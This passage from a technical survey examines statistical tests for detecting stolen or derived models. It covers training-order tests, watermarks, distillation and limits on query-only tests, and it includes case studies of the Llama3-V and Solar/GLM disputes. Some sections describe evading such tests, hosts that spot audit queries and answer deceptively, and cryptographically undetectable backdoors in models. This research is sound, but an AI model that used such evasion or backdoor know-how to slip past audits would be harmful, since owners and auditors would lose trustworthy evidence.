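| Suspect model | p-value against the order of the original Pile | p-value against the order of the deduplicated Pile |
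|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, original Pile | about 10⁻¹⁸⁴ | 0.95 |
| Chat model made from it | about 10⁻¹⁶¹ | 0.90 |
| Pythia 12B, deduplicated Pile | 0.93 | about 10⁻¹⁵⁷ |
| Chat model made from it | 0.57 | about 10⁻⁵³ |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models derived from Pythia and 12 from OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion weights. Other developers had modified most of these by ordinary fine-tuning, training on human preferences, or averaging the weights of several models. In their summary, they report a p-value of at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, but their detailed results contain seven exceptions. The three OLMo exceptions still had p-values below 10⁻⁴, and one of the four Pythia exceptions had a p-value of about 10⁻⁵.

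The test did not detect the other three Pythia models, which had p-values from 0.03 to about 0.6. All were at the smallest scale tested. Their loss on the pretraining text had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, so the probability of a typical token had fallen by a factor of 4 to 13. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that the training that let these models go undetected also badly damaged their quality. That may be too strong, because loss on general text is a poor measure of a specialised model. One of the three, fin-pythia-1.4b, appears from its name to be a finance model, and its developer may not have minded if it predicted other text badly. None of these developers was trying to evade detection.

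The published results also include about 120 comparisons between a model and a training order it didn't derive from. The lowest p-value was 0.014, about what one would expect from that many valid tests. A rival test, which compares how often two models predict the same next token, falsely indicated copying between two independent Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights, one from each series, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. The two models agreed on 80% of tokens, while one of them agreed with a fine-tuned copy of itself on only 77%.

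The training-order test revealed a mislabelled Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. The model was supposedly trained on the deduplicated Pile, but its p-value was 0.91 against that dataset's training order and 10⁻⁶⁰ against the original Pile's.

### What does the guarantee cover?

A low p-value is evidence of some connection with the owner's training run, but the connection need not be theft. For example, the Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion weights trained on the original Pile all correlate strongly with the same data order because their developers used it for all of them, although none is a copy of another. If an owner publishes both the data and the order, an honest developer who reuses them will fail the test. Sharing only the data does not cause this problem. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), which uses the same definition of independence for tests that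 require the weights, reports broadly spread p-values for two 7-billion-weight models trained on the same data with different starting weights and a different order, as expected for independent models.

The guarantee also averages over the orders the owner might have drawn, not over the developers the owner might accuse. Language models largely agree about which texts are predictable, so if the shuffle put predictable texts late, many independent models would correlate with the order at once. With α at 1%, most owners would wrongly accuse nobody, but an unlucky few could wrongly accuse a large share of all developers. Dividing by the reference model's probabilities reduces this danger. A much stricter α makes it negligible, and the test is usually powerful enough to allow one.

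The false positive rate is guaranteed only if the owner shuffled the texts honestly. A dishonest owner could invent an order after seeing the suspect's answers, but a timestamped commitment made before the suspect existed would rule that out. The owner could still commit to an order that puts predictable texts slightly later than chance would. A correlation of 0.01 between predictability and position is invisible to anyone inspecting the list, and it could make many independent models fail the test. If the owner only had to provide the seed of a random number generator, they could try seeds until one gave a suitable order. About 100 million attempts would be enough to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁸ on a given model.

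The remedy is similar to the one for Chain & Hash. The owner first commits to the training data, and then someone else supplies a random number that determines the shuffle. The judge can also run the test on models known to be independent, since the test would tend to flag them too if the shuffle were biased. Both precautions require some planning, and the random number doesn't help an owner who has already finished training.

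An owner who doesn't want to reveal all the training data can reveal part of it, such as only the relative order of the Wikipedia articles, as Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest. The test remains valid on a subset as long as the owner shuffled the data, although the smaller sample reduces its power. Many developers train in several phases with different data, in which case the test applies within each phase.

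### A thief who keeps training

None of this guarantees that the test will catch a thief, though ordinary further training seems to be a weak defence against it. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained a Pythia model for another 70,000 steps, then tested it on the order of its first 70,000, and the p-value was still about 10⁻⁶⁶. An OLMo model trained on a further 544 billion reshuffled tokens still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, although the owner had to test 64 million tokens. For a later version trained on 2.3 trillion more, the p-value was below 10⁻⁴ with 256 million tokens tested.

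A thief who knows the order could try to lower the correlation directly. If the thief trained the stolen model on the earliest 0.3% of the owner's texts until they ranked above nearly all the others, those texts would move from the middle of the ranking, on average, to the top. This would lower the rank correlation by about 0.01, enough to cancel the signal in the example above. For Pythia, 0.3% of the training data is about 1 billion of the 300 billion tokens. The owner could leave the earliest texts out of the test, but the thief could also spread the extra training more evenly.

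This is only a rough calculation, and no one appears to have tried the attack. Potts, who helped develop the test, leaves open whether there is an easy way to cheat it. Kuditipudi and colleagues want the test to work without secrecy. Its false positive rate doesn't depend on secrecy, but its power against a determined thief is probably higher if the order stays secret until there is a dispute.

### When the suspect returns only text

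The main experiments used the probabilities the suspect assigns to each text, which many services don't provide. The owner can estimate them by sending the beginning of a training text and checking whether the suspect continues it with the right token. Kuditipudi and colleagues did this with three million texts and an unmodified OLMo model. One attempt per text gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴, and four attempts gave about 10⁻⁶. Sixteen attempts were no better than four and gave a slightly higher p-value.

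Even one attempt per text means three million queries. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a larger test, on 64 million tokens, would cost only about $180 at the May 2025 prices of a small commercial model, but their method would take 56 million requests. That is more than three times the traffic in Anthropic's complaint about the Chinese companies, and the host would surely notice and could refuse to answer. The experiment also used a model that simply continues whatever text it receives, while a chat service may reply to a fragment instead.

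Another version of the test uses only text the suspect has already produced. The owner repeats the last part of the training run several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model and two retrained versions, the median p-value was about 0.001. This p-value is not exact, because the calculation assumes the scores follow a bell curve. If the owner only ranked the original against the two retrained versions, the p-value could never be lower than one in three. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried counting phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data. This method requires no retraining, but it needed several hundred thousand tokens or more to give consistently low p-values.

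### Distilled copies

Distillation, which defeated many of the fingerprints on image classifiers, also defeats the training-order test. A student model trained on the answers of the owner's model never sees the owner's data in its original order, and the answers contain hardly any trace of that order. Potts reports that a signal appeared in pilot experiments only with enormous amounts of distilled text, possibly as much as the owner's entire training data.

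*A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) tries to detect distillation by training "shadow" models, some on answers from the owner's model and others independently, and checking which group the suspect resembles more. In a small experiment with α set to 2%, the method detected every distilled model and flagged none of the independent ones. But the shadow models only approximate what an innocent developer might have built, so the error rate again depends on an estimate.

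For an exact error rate, the owner needs a random choice that passes into the answers, such as a watermark key. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) compares the owner's real key with decoy keys drawn in the same way. The owner's model writes answers under each key. A small fixed model then computes a gradient from each set of answers, which is the direction its weights would move to make that text more probable. The owner does the same with the suspect's answers, removes the directions that unwatermarked models have in common, and ranks the keys by how closely their gradients align with the suspect's. The p-value has the same form as before, with decoy keys in place of shuffles. An accusation at the 0.1% level therefore requires at least 999 decoys, and the owner must generate text once under each.

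Chang and colleagues tested this on 1,200 students distilled from a 14-billion-parameter model. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the new test detected 79% of the students when the watermark used the shortest context and 45% when it used a context of three tokens. An earlier test, which counts the tokens favoured by the watermark, detected 29% and 1.3% respectively. The new test still worked after quantization, pruning and reinforcement learning.

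The thieves in these experiments generally trained on the watermarked answers unaltered, but Pan and colleagues found that rewriting the text first badly weakened the inherited marks. Chang and colleagues also found that further training on unwatermarked text can make the mark harder to detect from a student's answers. The trace remains in the student's weights, which an owner who can only query the model can't inspect.

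## Is there a limit that no query-only test can pass?

Each test described so far misses some stolen models. A better test might catch more, but any query-only test can use only the suspect model's answers. If a thief can make those answers look exactly like an independent model's, no analysis of them will reveal the theft. If the answers differ only a little, a simple bound limits how well any query-only test can do.

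### How far apart are the answers?

Suppose the judge keeps a record of the owner's secret key or trigger set, the questions, and the suspect's answers. The record includes the key because answers that look ordinary without it may follow a pattern that can be detected only with it. Let P be the probability distribution of this record when the suspect is independent, and Q its distribution when the suspect is stolen. The randomness comes from the owner's secret choices, the suspect's training, and any randomness in its answers. A test is a set R of records for which the judge says "stolen". Its false positive rate is P(R), its power is Q(R), and its false negative rate is 1 − Q(R).

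The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in probability over all possible sets of records:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_R\,\big[Q(R)-P(R)\big].$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same record. Adding the two error rates gives

$$P(R)+\big(1-Q(R)\big)=1-\big[Q(R)-P(R)\big]\;\ge\;1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The bound also holds for a judge who tosses coins, since that only averages over several sets R. The judge reaches it by saying "stolen" for exactly those records that are more probable under Q than under P. In work on an unrelated detection problem, *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) derives the same result from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about hypothesis tests.

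If the distance is 0.30 and the judge allows a false positive rate of 1%, the false negative rate is at least 69%, so the power is at most 31%. If the distance is zero, the power equals the false positive rate, so the test is no better than accusing models at random.

Actual power can be well below the bound. In the earlier example of 20 trigger inputs, an independent model matched each with probability 0.1 and a carefully retrained copy with probability 0.2. The distance between the distributions of their match counts is 0.47, so at a false positive rate of 1.1% the bound allows 48% power, but the best test has only 20%.

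Asking more questions helps, but if the answers are statistically independent, the distance for N answers is at most N times the distance for one. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) uses a similar bound for detecting planted behaviour. If the distance is 0.001 per answer, an owner who wants 99% power and a 1% false positive rate needs at least 980 answers, and can need far more. For example, if an independent model gives a particular answer 50% of the time and a stolen model gives it 50.1% of the time, the owner needs more than five million answers.

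All this treats the stolen model's behaviour as known, but the thief chooses it. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) gives an example of why this matters. An honest source produces numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. One dishonest source produces only numbers below a half, and another only numbers above it. Each is at a distance of 0.5 from the honest source, but a test that sees one number can't have power above its false positive rate against both, because choosing between the dishonest sources by coin toss reproduces the honest one exactly. A thief could mix several kinds of retraining in the same way, so measuring the distance for each kind separately can make a test look better than it is.

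A guarantee therefore has to cover every way of training a stolen model and every independent model, two sets that Yang and colleagues call theoretically infinite. Published guarantees cover much less. For example, the one in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* assumes that the suspect's developer used the same training procedure that produced the shadow models.

### What does it cost to look independent?

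A thief who deletes the stolen model and trains a new one on honestly acquired data is at distance zero from an independent developer. No test should flag that model, because nothing in it came from the owner. The harder case is a thief who keeps most of the stolen model's value while removing most of the evidence. This is profitable if stealing, retraining and any lost accuracy together cost less than honest training. A test that a determined thief can always evade may still deter theft if evasion costs about as much as honest training.

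Designers of watermarks often rely on this argument. *REFIT* (2019), a study of watermark removal, reasons that someone with enough data to train a good model has little motive to take the risk, and Adi and colleagues assumed much the same. But a thief may lack only one thing that honest training requires, such as the labels that Shafieinejad and colleagues' thief got for free. Any accuracy lost through adversarial training also makes evasion less worthwhile.

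Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, turned the argument into a theorem. They accept that no watermark can withstand someone who knows enough to train an unmarked model, so they assume the thief's knowledge is limited. Their watermark adds a small random number to each token's bias in a language model's final layer, making the model slightly more or less likely to produce that token. The secret key, Δ, is the list of these n numbers, one per token in the vocabulary, each with mean 0 and variance ε². An owner who can see the suspect's weights subtracts the model's biases before watermarking from the suspect's biases, then takes the inner product of the difference with Δ to get a score. For an exact copy, the score is Δ·Δ, or about nε².

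Suppose the thief then changes the biases by a vector v, so that the score becomes

$$\Delta\cdot\Delta+v\cdot\Delta .$$

The thief wants their change to the biases, v, to point opposite to the owner's change, Δ, but doesn't know Δ. Whatever v the thief picks, v·Δ averages zero and has a standard deviation of ε‖v‖. For a result z standard deviations below average to cancel a score of nε², v must have a length of nε/z. The length of Δ is only about √n·ε, so the thief has to change the biases √n/z times as much as the owner did, which is about 75 times as much with 50,000 tokens and z = 3. Christ and colleagues prove a precise version of this and conclude that a thief who removes the watermark ends up with a bad model.

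The owner can also estimate the score from about 300 tokens of the suspect's text by adding up the key's values for the distinct tokens. In experiments on two open language models, the strongest attack cut the detection rate to 50% only by reducing the text's quality score to 0 out of 100.

The theorem depends on the thief not knowing the original biases. A thief with an unmarked model that uses the same vocabulary would know roughly how common each token should be, and could probably undo much of the change. For tests on text, the proof also covers only thieves who alter the final biases, not those who train a new model.

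### Three games

Another approach is to limit how much each side can compute. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024, since revised), Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues study what is possible under such limits for a given classification task. A task consists of a source of ordinary inputs and, for each input, a correct label that is one of two possible labels. They measure a party's resources by the size of the logical circuit it can use, which is roughly the number of elementary operations. A model is acceptable if it errs on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. They then define three games between a party that asks questions and a party that answers them.

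In the watermark game, the owner trains an acceptable model and prepares secret queries. The thief receives both and must answer the queries. The owner wins if every thief with limited resources gets more than a fraction 2ε of the queries wrong and can't distinguish them from ordinary inputs. Some party with the owner's resources must also be able to get at most 2ε wrong, which is meant to protect independent developers. Many errors therefore count as evidence of theft, as with a trigger set whose expected answers are wrong.

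In the adversarial defence game, the defender trains an acceptable model and shows it to an attacker, who responds with queries. The defender wins if the model errs on a fraction of at most 7ε of the queries or if the defender recognises the attack. The defender must not flag ordinary inputs as attacks.

A transferable attack doesn't depend on any particular model. The attacker produces queries that look ordinary, but every party with the stated resources makes too many errors on them, even though those resources are enough to train an acceptable model.

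Głuch and colleagues prove that every classification task that can be learned within the smaller budget shown below has at least one of the three:

| Outcome | Resources of the party asking | Resources of the party answering |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | S | less than about √S / log S |
| Adversarial defence | less than about √S / log S | about S |
| Transferable attack | S | S |

If S is a trillion operations, √S / log S is about 25,000. The theorem also requires this smaller budget to be large enough to read the model and the queries. A model with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits to describe, so S would have to be at least about 10²⁴, ignoring constants. At that size, the watermark would hold only against a thief who could do little more than read the weights.

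### Why at least one outcome must exist

The proof combines the games into one. The owner chooses a circuit that produces a model and some queries, and the thief chooses a circuit that produces answers and a guess about whether this is a test. Half the time, the thief receives the owner's queries and scores by answering well or guessing that this is a test. The other half, the thief receives ordinary inputs and scores only by answering well and guessing that this is not a test. The thief also scores whenever the owner's model is inaccurate. Since one side's gain is the other's loss and the number of circuits is finite, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that each side has a best random mixture of circuits. The thief's expected score under best play is a fixed number, the value of the game.

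If the value is at least 19/24, the thief's mixture does well against every owner of that size. A defender can then build an adversarial defence by training an acceptable model, running the mixture on incoming queries, and raising the alarm if the mixture raises it or if the mixture's answers differ too often from the model's.

If the value is lower, the owner's mixture produces queries that no small thief can reliably answer or recognise. If some party with the larger budget S can answer them, the queries form a watermark. Otherwise, they form a transferable attack.

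The square root arises because playing a mixture takes roughly the square of the resources needed for any one strategy in it. The number of circuits of size s grows roughly like 2 to the power s log s, and the best mixture might use all of them. But Lipton and Young proved in 1994 that a random choice among only about s log s circuits does almost as well. A single circuit containing all of those has size about s², ignoring logarithmic factors.

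### Reading the theorem as a limit on ownership tests

Głuch and colleagues don't state their theorem in terms of false positives and false negatives, so what follows is an interpretation. If a watermark exists, verification can work against a thief with far fewer resources than the owner. An adversarial defence leads to false negatives, because a thief with enough resources can answer the trigger set correctly or recognise it and respond differently. In the proof, the thief's mixture works on any accurate model that a small owner supplies, including a stolen one. A transferable attack leads to false positives, because a dishonest owner can make independent models fail, as Liu and colleagues did in practice.

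On this reading, even the watermark outcome is much weaker than reliable verification. In the formal theorem, a well-resourced honest party passes with probability at least 21/24, and a small thief with probability at most 19/24. The false positive rate could therefore be as high as 12.5% and the power as low as 21%. The two error rates could sum to 92%, which corresponds to a total variation distance of only 0.08.

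The protection for independent developers is also limited. Głuch and colleagues describe it as preventing false positives on independently trained models, but their definition requires only that one party with the owner's resources can pass. An honest developer with as few resources as the thief must fail, so the test would wrongly identify a small company's own model as stolen. When owner and thief have similar resources, which must be common in real disputes, the theorem doesn't guarantee a watermark or a defence.

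The theorem also gives no practical way to build any of the three, because finding the best mixtures would mean searching through all circuits of a given size. Głuch and colleagues suggest replacing the circuits with neural networks and using algorithms designed for large games, but they ran no experiments.

The theorem covers only classification. Its proof relies on the fact that, with only a few possible labels, finding the right answer is the same task as checking one. Judging an essay is a different task from writing one, so the result doesn't automatically extend to language models. For generated text and images, *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result. It assumes that a thief can check an answer's quality and can make small changes, such as replacing a word, without lowering it. The thief makes many such changes, discarding any that reduce the quality,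 until the answer is so different from the original that the watermark is gone. This has to be repeated for every answer, so the amount of computation still matters.

### Can a task have more than one outcome?

The theorem guarantees at least one outcome, and Głuch and colleagues argue that some tasks have two. They consider tasks of bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the possible labelling rules can label in every combination. For instance, rules that divide a circle in half have a VC dimension of 2, because they can label two points in all four ways but never three in all eight. For these tasks, they prove that a defender with enough resources has an adversarial defence even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

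They also describe a task of this kind that is supposed to have a watermark. Exactly d of the 100d² possible inputs have the label +1. The owner trains the model to answer −1 on some of the +1 inputs in the training data, then randomly sends the thief either those inputs or ordinary ones. A thief limited to d/100 operations sees too few examples to tell which kind it received.

However, the proof seems to have a gap. To pass, an honest developer's model would have to answer +1 on the owner's chosen inputs. But +1 inputs are so rare that a separate training sample would contain hardly any of the same ones. The honest model would therefore answer −1 and fail whenever the owner sent the chosen inputs, just as the stolen model does.

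A small change appears to repair the example. Suppose each of N inputs has a random label. The owner learns every label but reverses the model's answers on ten inputs. The owner again sends either those ten inputs or ten ordinary ones. A thief who has seen the labels of only one input in a thousand almost certainly can't tell which set it received, so it doesn't know whether to repeat the model's answers or reverse them. The thief fails about half the time, while a developer who has seen every label always passes. The VC dimension is N, so a defender with enough resources also has a defence. The example can have both a watermark and a defence because the watermark works only against a thief who has seen too little to learn the task.

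Głuch and colleagues also construct a task that has a transferable attack. The inputs are points on a circle, labelled according to a hidden line through its centre. Half of them are encrypted with a scheme that lets anyone compute on the data without decrypting it. The attacker finds the approximate position of the line, picks points very close to it and encrypts them. A defender would need to know the line much more precisely to label these points, and can't see that they are all close to it. If ε is small enough, this works even against a defender with more resources than the attacker. The example technically falls outside the main theorem, because an encrypted answer can take many forms.

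They also prove that any task with a transferable attack must involve the kind of computational difficulty that cryptography relies on. The altered pictures in Liu and colleagues' false claims don't meet the strict definition of a transferable attack, since adversarially trained models resisted many of them.

### Backdoors that no one can find

Cryptography can also hide behaviour inside a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does this with digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The modified classifier checks the input's least significant details for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the answer the key holder wants, and otherwise it answers as before. For someone without the key who can only query the two models, finding even one input on which they differ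 is computationally infeasible. Seeing some signed inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, and further training by gradient descent, the usual method, doesn't remove the mechanism.

As a watermark, this would have very few false positives, because an independent model would ignore the signature and give its usual answer. But it wouldn't survive if the thief copied the model by querying it, since every answer the thief collects would be the same without the watermark. No planted behaviour that is completely undetectable through queries could survive this kind of copying.

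A thief who has the weights can try to disable the backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to each input and combining the results can work if the noise is somewhat larger than the alteration that carries the signature. An owner who expects this can use larger alterations.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) presents methods that provably remove some undetectable backdoors using only queries. They work out the answer to one input from the answers to random ones. For example, if f is a linear function, f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any random r. Neither x + r nor r on its own reveals anything about x, so a signature hidden in x never reaches the model. The method that removes every backdoor at once assumes that the correct labels follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, which labels for photographs may not do.

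Ordinary training can't install a signature check. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies hidden triggers that enter a model only through the labels of its training data. A training procedure that installs the rule for recognising a trigger has learned that rule from labelled examples. Anyone else with as many examples could learn it the same way, so a rule that is too hard to learn is also too hard to install. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit by building the check into the model directly or by manipulating the random numbers used in training.

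Kaneko tested two rules on language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For a rule that depended on one secret position, the trigger became more effective as reconstructions of the rule became more accurate. For a rule based on a cryptographic problem, both the trigger and the reconstructions stayed at chance. Reconstruction is of limited use to a thief who faces an ordinary trigger set, because it needs labelled examples of the triggers, which the owner keeps secret.

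### Useful queries tend to stand out

The watermark game requires queries that look ordinary, which conflicts with making them informative. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) finds the same conflict in related tests, which check whether a hosting company has secretly modified a customer's model. These tests use inputs whose answers are especially likely to change if the model is modified. Let D be the probability that a modification changes the answer to a test input, minus the same probability for an ordinary input. The paper proves that the total variation distance between the distributions of test inputs and ordinary inputs is at least D. The host can exploit this distance by making another modified version of the model and flagging as tests the inputs on which it disagrees with the original. If half the inputs are tests, the host classifies an input correctly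 with probability (1 + D)/2.

For the five schemes examined, D averaged between 0.06 and 0.42, so this rule would be right between 53% and 71% of the time. Detectors trained on other features of the inputs did far better. When the host knew which scheme the customer used, these detectors recognised 96% to 100% of test inputs and wrongly flagged at most 5% of ordinary ones. They recognised as few as 54% of test inputs when the scheme was missing from their training data.

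A similar argument seems to apply to ownership. A trigger set is informative because stolen and independent models disagree on it more often than on ordinary inputs. Suppose a host has an independent model that disagrees with the stolen one on 5% of ordinary inputs and 90% of trigger inputs. The host could flag every input on which the two models disagree and return the independent model's answer. This would catch 90% of the trigger inputs and wrongly flag 5% of customers' questions. The independent model doesn't have to be as good as the stolen one.

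An owner can avoid standing out by spreading weak evidence over many ordinary-looking questions, as the French watermark does.

### Auditing a model that can change

A thief who doesn't recognise the questions during a test may still work out afterwards what they were. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers an auditor who checks whether a platform's classifier gives favourable decisions to two groups at the same rate. The platform must answer a repeated question consistently, but after the audit it can switch to any model that agrees with the answers already given.

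If the platform's models are flexible enough to produce any combination of answers, the difference between the two groups' rates can still vary over a range of

$$2-(a+b),$$

where a and b are the shares of each group that the auditor has asked about. An audit covering 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8 out of a maximum of 2. The range depends on how many people the auditor asks about in each group, not on which ones, so no clever choice of questions beats random sampling. Godinot and colleagues extend this to models that can memorise arbitrary answers to a limited set of inputs and still be accurate elsewhere, as many large models can. In experiments on three datasets, more flexible models were harder to audit.

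This theorem doesn't directly limit ownership tests, because it concerns an average over a whole population, while an ownership test looks for traces of a particular history. A secret trigger set can also be far more informative than random inputs. But the theorem suggests that an owner should use each trigger set only once, because a thief with a flexible model can train it to give innocent answers to known triggers without affecting much else.

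A host who recognises the questions during the test needs to change only a few answers to alter the result. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses this for fairness audits. If the smaller group accounts for 50 of the questions, each changed answer can narrow the gap between the groups by two percentage points, so eight changes can cut a 20-point gap to below 5 points. Ownership tests can be just as easy to evade. In the earlier example with 20 trigger inputs and a threshold of 6, a model that gives 8 expected answers escapes if the host changes three of them.

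According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), an auditor has to know in advance what honest answers would probably look like to notice such manipulation. In an ownership test, that again means estimating how independent models behave. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* proposes a cryptographic protocol that stops the provider from tailoring its answers to the audit questions. The provider would presumably have to take part in the protocol. A court might be able to order this, but a thief is unlikely to volunteer.

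## What should be concluded from a positive or a negative result?

When a test flags a model, the probability that the model is stolen depends on both the test's error rates and how common theft is among the models tested.

### How common is theft?

Suppose an owner tests 1,000 suspect models, of which 10 are stolen, using a test with a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 60%. The test flags 6 of the stolen models and about 50 of the 990 independent ones, so only about one in nine flagged models is stolen. The table shows how this fraction changes as the false positive rate falls and the power stays the same.

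| False positive rate | Stolen models flagged | Independent models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 49.5 | 11% |
| 1% | 6 | 9.9 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 0.99 | 86% |
| One in a million | 6 | 0.001 | 99.98% |

The general rule is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{stolen}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{independent}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{P(\text{stolen})}{P(\text{independent})}\times\frac{\text{power}}{\text{false positive rate}}.$$

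At a 5% false positive rate, a flag multiplies the odds of theft by 12, from 1:99 to 12:99, which is a probability of about 11%. If the owner already thought theft was 50% likely, perhaps because the developer's accounts had sent millions of strange queries, the same flag would raise the probability to 92%. Someone who scans every model on a public download site has no such prior evidence, so most of their flags will be wrong.

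Developers face the same problem when many owners test one model. If 20 owners each run a test with a 5% false positive rate on an innocent developer's model, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them flags it is 64%.

A second test helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. In the example, retesting the flagged models with an unrelated method of the same quality would leave about 3.6 stolen models and 2.5 independent ones, so 59% of the models still flagged would be stolen. Repeating dataset inference with the same badly matched public pictures would add almost no information, because an independent model that was wrongly flagged once would probably be flagged again.

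No one could establish a false positive rate of one in a million by experiment, since that would take tests on about three million independent models with no false positives. The rate has to be calculated from a random choice the owner made, such as a canary or the order of the training data. Even then, the calculation covers only chance matches. If one of the 1,000 suspects was lawfully derived from the owner's model and the test flags it too, one in seven flagged models isn't stolen, however small the p-values are.

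### What does a negative result rule out?

In the first example, about 945 models pass the test, and 4 of them are stolen. Passing lowers the probability of theft from 1% to 0.4%. If theft seemed 50% likely before the test, passing lowers the probability only to 30%.

Those figures assume that the test would catch this thief 60% of the time, but the owner can't know this when the thief may have trained the model to evade the test. The disguises described earlier left dataset inference inconclusive and made most fingerprint checks fail. If a disguise cuts that 60% to 5%, the same as the false positive rate, a negative result leaves the probability of theft unchanged.

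A positive result from that weakened test would also be worthless. But if the false positive rate were one in a million, a positive result would multiply the odds of theft by 50,000, even with only 5% power. An owner who doesn't know what the thief did can therefore rely on a positive result from a test with an exact false positive rate, but not on a negative one.

A negative result makes it less likely that a model was carelessly copied, which is useful because some people who copy models do little to hide it. But it shouldn't be used to certify that a model is independent, because a thief could then retrain a stolen model until it passed and show the result to customers.

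### Screening before legal action

If owners use a black-box test to decide whether to sue, as Szyller and colleagues expect, its false positives cost them money too. If each case in the first example cost $1 million to pursue, the owner would spend about $55 million to catch six thieves, and nearly $50 million of that would go on cases against independent developers. Those developers would also have to pay for their defence.

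A lenient screen can still make sense if the next step is private and takes little effort, such as a stricter test with new queries, but much less so if the next step is a lawsuit or a public accusation.

Screening with dataset inference also exposes the owner's private examples, which may be unacceptable for a hospital or an insurer. Szyller and colleagues mention oblivious inference, a cryptographic method that would let the owner query a model without revealing the inputs, but everyone involved, including the thief, would have to update their software.

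### A test on unpublished data

Query evidence worked unusually well in a dispute over Llama3-V, a model for pictures and text that two Stanford students and a colleague released in 2024. Users noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. A user named pzc163 opened an online discussion accusing Llama3-V's developers of stealing the MiniCPM team's work, and the team posted the results of its own investigation there.

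The team had trained its model to read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips, using recent scans it had not published. It showed 1,000 of these images to several models built on Llama 3 and counted how often each pair gave exactly the same answer. Llama3-V and MiniCPM agreed on 87% of the images, and no other pair agreed on any. Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM misread 194, including 182 that both misread. These figures imply that the two models gave the same wrong answer about 120 times, and shared wrong answers are harder to explain by skill than shared right ones.

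This resembles dataset inference, but the effect is much larger. A developer without the scans would have had little chance of training a model to read the characters, so the team didn't have to look for a slight difference in margins. Few owners have a model with a secret ability like this to test, and a thief who knew about the ability could remove it through training.

Llama3-V's weights were also public, and the MiniCPM team found that they ran on its own code once the parameters were renamed. According to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*, the two students then apologised, admitted that their architecture was "very similar" and said the model had been taken down. Nasery and colleagues credit black-box fingerprinting for the withdrawal. It probably contributed, but the MiniCPM team published the black-box evidence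 and the evidence from the weights at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

### Comparing weights

A model's weights seem to offer more direct evidence than its answers, but comparing them can also produce false positives. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the South Korean company Sionic AI, accused a rival, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required teams to train their models from scratch. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reported that Ko had found a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the signals inside each layer.

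Ko had measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm parameters are mostly positive, and this alone makes the similarity high. Suppose the parameters of two models vary around their averages in completely unrelated ways, and let v₁ and v₂ be the standard deviation divided by the average for each model. The cosine similarity is then about

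$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+v_1^2)(1+v_2^2)}}.$$

If both ratios are 0.2, this gives 0.96 for models that have nothing to do with each other.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* later corrected the mistake by subtracting each model's average before computing the cosine, which makes it the Pearson correlation. It also added comparisons with Microsoft's Phi, which is unrelated to Solar or GLM, and with INTELLECT-3, which another developer fine-tuned from GLM.

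| Models compared | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By the original measure, Phi looked even more like a copy of GLM than Solar did. Comparing GLM and Solar layers at different depths could also have served as a check. A derived model should resemble the original much more closely at the same depth than at different depths, but the average cosine similarity was 0.950 for matching layers and 0.940 for layers at different depths.

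The corrected figures remove the evidence against Upstage, but they don't prove its independence. Sionic AI notes that these LayerNorm parameters make up less than 0.0002% of the model. A thief could also hide a match without changing the model's answers, by multiplying each LayerNorm parameter by a different factor and dividing the weights that receive its output by that factor.

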